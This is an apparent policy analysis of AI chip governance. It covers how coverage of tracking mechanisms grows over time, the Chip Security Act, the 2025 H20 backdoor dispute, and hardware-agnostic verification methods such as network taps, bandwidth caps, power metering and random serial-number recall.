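Coverage is the share of the world's AI computing capacity that carries a working mechanism. Suppose that no chip has one at the start, that the world stock doubles every year, and that a share s of new production is equipped. After t years the stock is 2ᵗ times its original size, and everything beyond the original amount is new. Coverage is therefore

s × (2ᵗ − 1) ÷ 2ᵗ = s × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

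With s = 0.9 and t = 3, coverage is 79 percent. The 21 percent without the mechanism consists of older chips (12.5 percentage points) and new chips made outside the coalition (8.75 points).

The table starts from a stock of 32 million H100-equivalents and assumes that nobody retires any. All amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Share of new production equipped | Years | World stock | Coverage | Older chips | Made outside | Total without mechanism |
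|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 64 | 45% | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| 90% | 3 | 256 | 79% | 32 | 22 | 54 |
| 90% | 5 | 1,024 | 87% | 32 | 99 | 131 |
| 70% | 1 | 64 | 35% | 32 | 10 | 42 |
| 70% | 3 | 256 | 61% | 32 | 67 | 99 |
| 70% | 5 | 1,024 | 68% | 32 | 298 | 330 |

At first, older chips limit coverage more than chips made outside the coalition do. Outside chips become the larger problem after about three and a half years if their share of production is 10 percent, and after about two years if it is 30 percent. Coverage can never rise above the coalition's share of production, s, however long the coalition waits. Software could add governance mechanisms to some older chips, as the H100 demonstration suggests, but the coalition can't update chips it didn't make.

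The percentage is a misleading measure of progress because the danger, as with a hidden cluster, depends on the amount of computing capacity without the mechanism, not on its share of the world total. In the 90 percent case, coverage rises from 79 to 87 percent between the third and fifth years, while the capacity without the mechanism more than doubles.

The Chip Security Act's exemption for domestic chips would greatly lower coverage. If half of the coalition's new chips stayed in the United States without a mechanism, s would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and coverage after three years would be 39 percent.

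### Export enforcement and treaties

A low figure like that might not trouble an export-control official, who wants to keep American chips out of places where they aren't allowed. Chips installed in Texas matter little until someone ships them abroad, and an Ascend made in Shanghai doesn't pose the same diversion risk. A producer outside the coalition weakens export enforcement mainly by giving buyers a substitute.

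A rival's unequipped chips can defeat a treaty's limit on AI training. By Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, if every new Nvidia chip carried a mechanism and no new Huawei chip did, the mechanism would cover 96 percent of the two companies' output. But if China could run half of Huawei's output for the year together, those chips would be enough to reach, within 90 days, even the highest training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

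### Whether tracking drives buyers away

American trade groups argue that mandatory tracking would drive customers to Chinese competitors, as Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports. DQIndia's opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as tracking-free. It adds that the bill's latest version raises the possibility of checking what work a chip does, and that this would worry customers more than a location check.

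The closest thing to a test came in July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had said about two weeks earlier that it would resume selling the H20 to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. Chinese officials then reportedly discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. When Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in December, it repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

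The dispute is good evidence that even a proposed mechanism can give a government a reason to reject foreign chips. It is weaker evidence about what buyers want. Beijing was already promoting domestic chips and may have used the security claim to help them. Chinese companies kept buying smuggled Nvidia chips despite the alleged backdoors and the lack of a warranty, which suggests that many cared more about performance.

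For now, avoiding American chips is expensive. If a Huawei Ascend 950DT costs $37,000 and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000, the Ascend buyer pays about six times as much for the same amount of low-precision arithmetic. Huawei also has too few chips to replace Nvidia abroad. Tracking is therefore unlikely to drive many commercial buyers away from American chips in the next year or two, though governments and armed forces may accept worse chips for security reasons. The risk of buyers switching will grow if Chinese chips improve and become plentiful.

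Location checks, which use a signed reply to a landmark, reveal much less than the Clipper Chip, to which critics compare them. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US proposal that would have given the government a way into encrypted communications. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* slightly overstates the bill's protections in arguing that it explicitly forbids kill switches. The June text prevents the bill from being read as requiring them, but doesn't stop a company from adding one or Congress from passing another law. Foster's plan for compulsory licences would give foreign buyers a better reason to worry than location checks do.

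### Why each side would distrust the other's hardware

A treaty could call for China to put an equivalent mechanism in its own accelerators, which would remove the gap in coverage and the advantage of selling chips without tracking. But the parties would struggle to agree on whose hardware to trust.

In Fleet Intelligence, the signatures depend on certificates from Nvidia, and Nvidia's service decides whether a chip passes. Chinese officials would have to trust that the US government hadn't forced Nvidia to approve false reports from American data centres or to prepare an update that disabled Chinese ones. American officials would have similar doubts about Huawei. A dishonest maker could also give two chips the same key, so that one responded to the landmarks while the other worked at a hidden site.

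Engineers from both countries could design the mechanism together and publish every detail. They would still have to confirm that the finished chips matched the design, because a fab could alter a small circuit among billions of transistors. Inspectors could take random chips apart. If a fraction f of the chips has been altered, a sample of n includes at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a state altered 100,000 out of 1 million chips, a random sample of 29 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors can therefore check a small sample, but they have to be able to recognise an altered chip. One way is to compare a scanned chip with its design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

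Joint control could reduce the fear of a shutdown. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that neither government could disable the other's chips alone. But a joint mechanism can't help with a fab that the host state hides, since that fab could leave the mechanism out of its chips.

### Monitoring that works with any chip

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on who made the accelerator. A network tap copies the data that chips exchange so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared work. Both sides could examine the device before installation, and some versions would fit existing data centres. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how to prove from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

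A simpler option is to limit traffic in and out of each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Text needs little bandwidth, so the chips could still answer users, but they couldn't easily join a large training run. The updates for a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them over a link of one gigabit a second takes about 19 minutes, so 100,000 exchanges would take three and a half years. A training method that exchanged updates a hundred times less often would cut the total to 13 days, so the treaty's members would have to revise the limit as methods improved.

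Inspectors could check a site's total computing by metering its power. If a site with 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and the declared work explains only 8.5, the rest is enough to run about 1,500 chips. The same percentage error hides more chips at larger sites, so a 5 percent error at a site with 100,000 chips could hide 5,000. Different kinds of work can also use similar amounts of power, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could expose a state trying to disguise a training run. Inspectors could also verify the declared work by rerunning samples of it, but they would need a computer that both governments trusted with the code.

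All these devices have to be installed at a known site, and someone has to make sure the owner doesn't route cables around them. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could begin immediately with ordinary inspections, counting chips and installing cameras. Inspections work for an Ascend as well as an Nvidia GPU, but they require more access than a remote location check.

Avellar and Grunewald propose one other check that would work with any make of chip. The verifier picks serial numbers at random and asks the owner to send those chips back at short notice. If 5 percent of a site's chips had gone elsewhere, 60 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The verifier needs a complete list of serial numbers, which for Ascends would have to come from inspected packaging lines in China.
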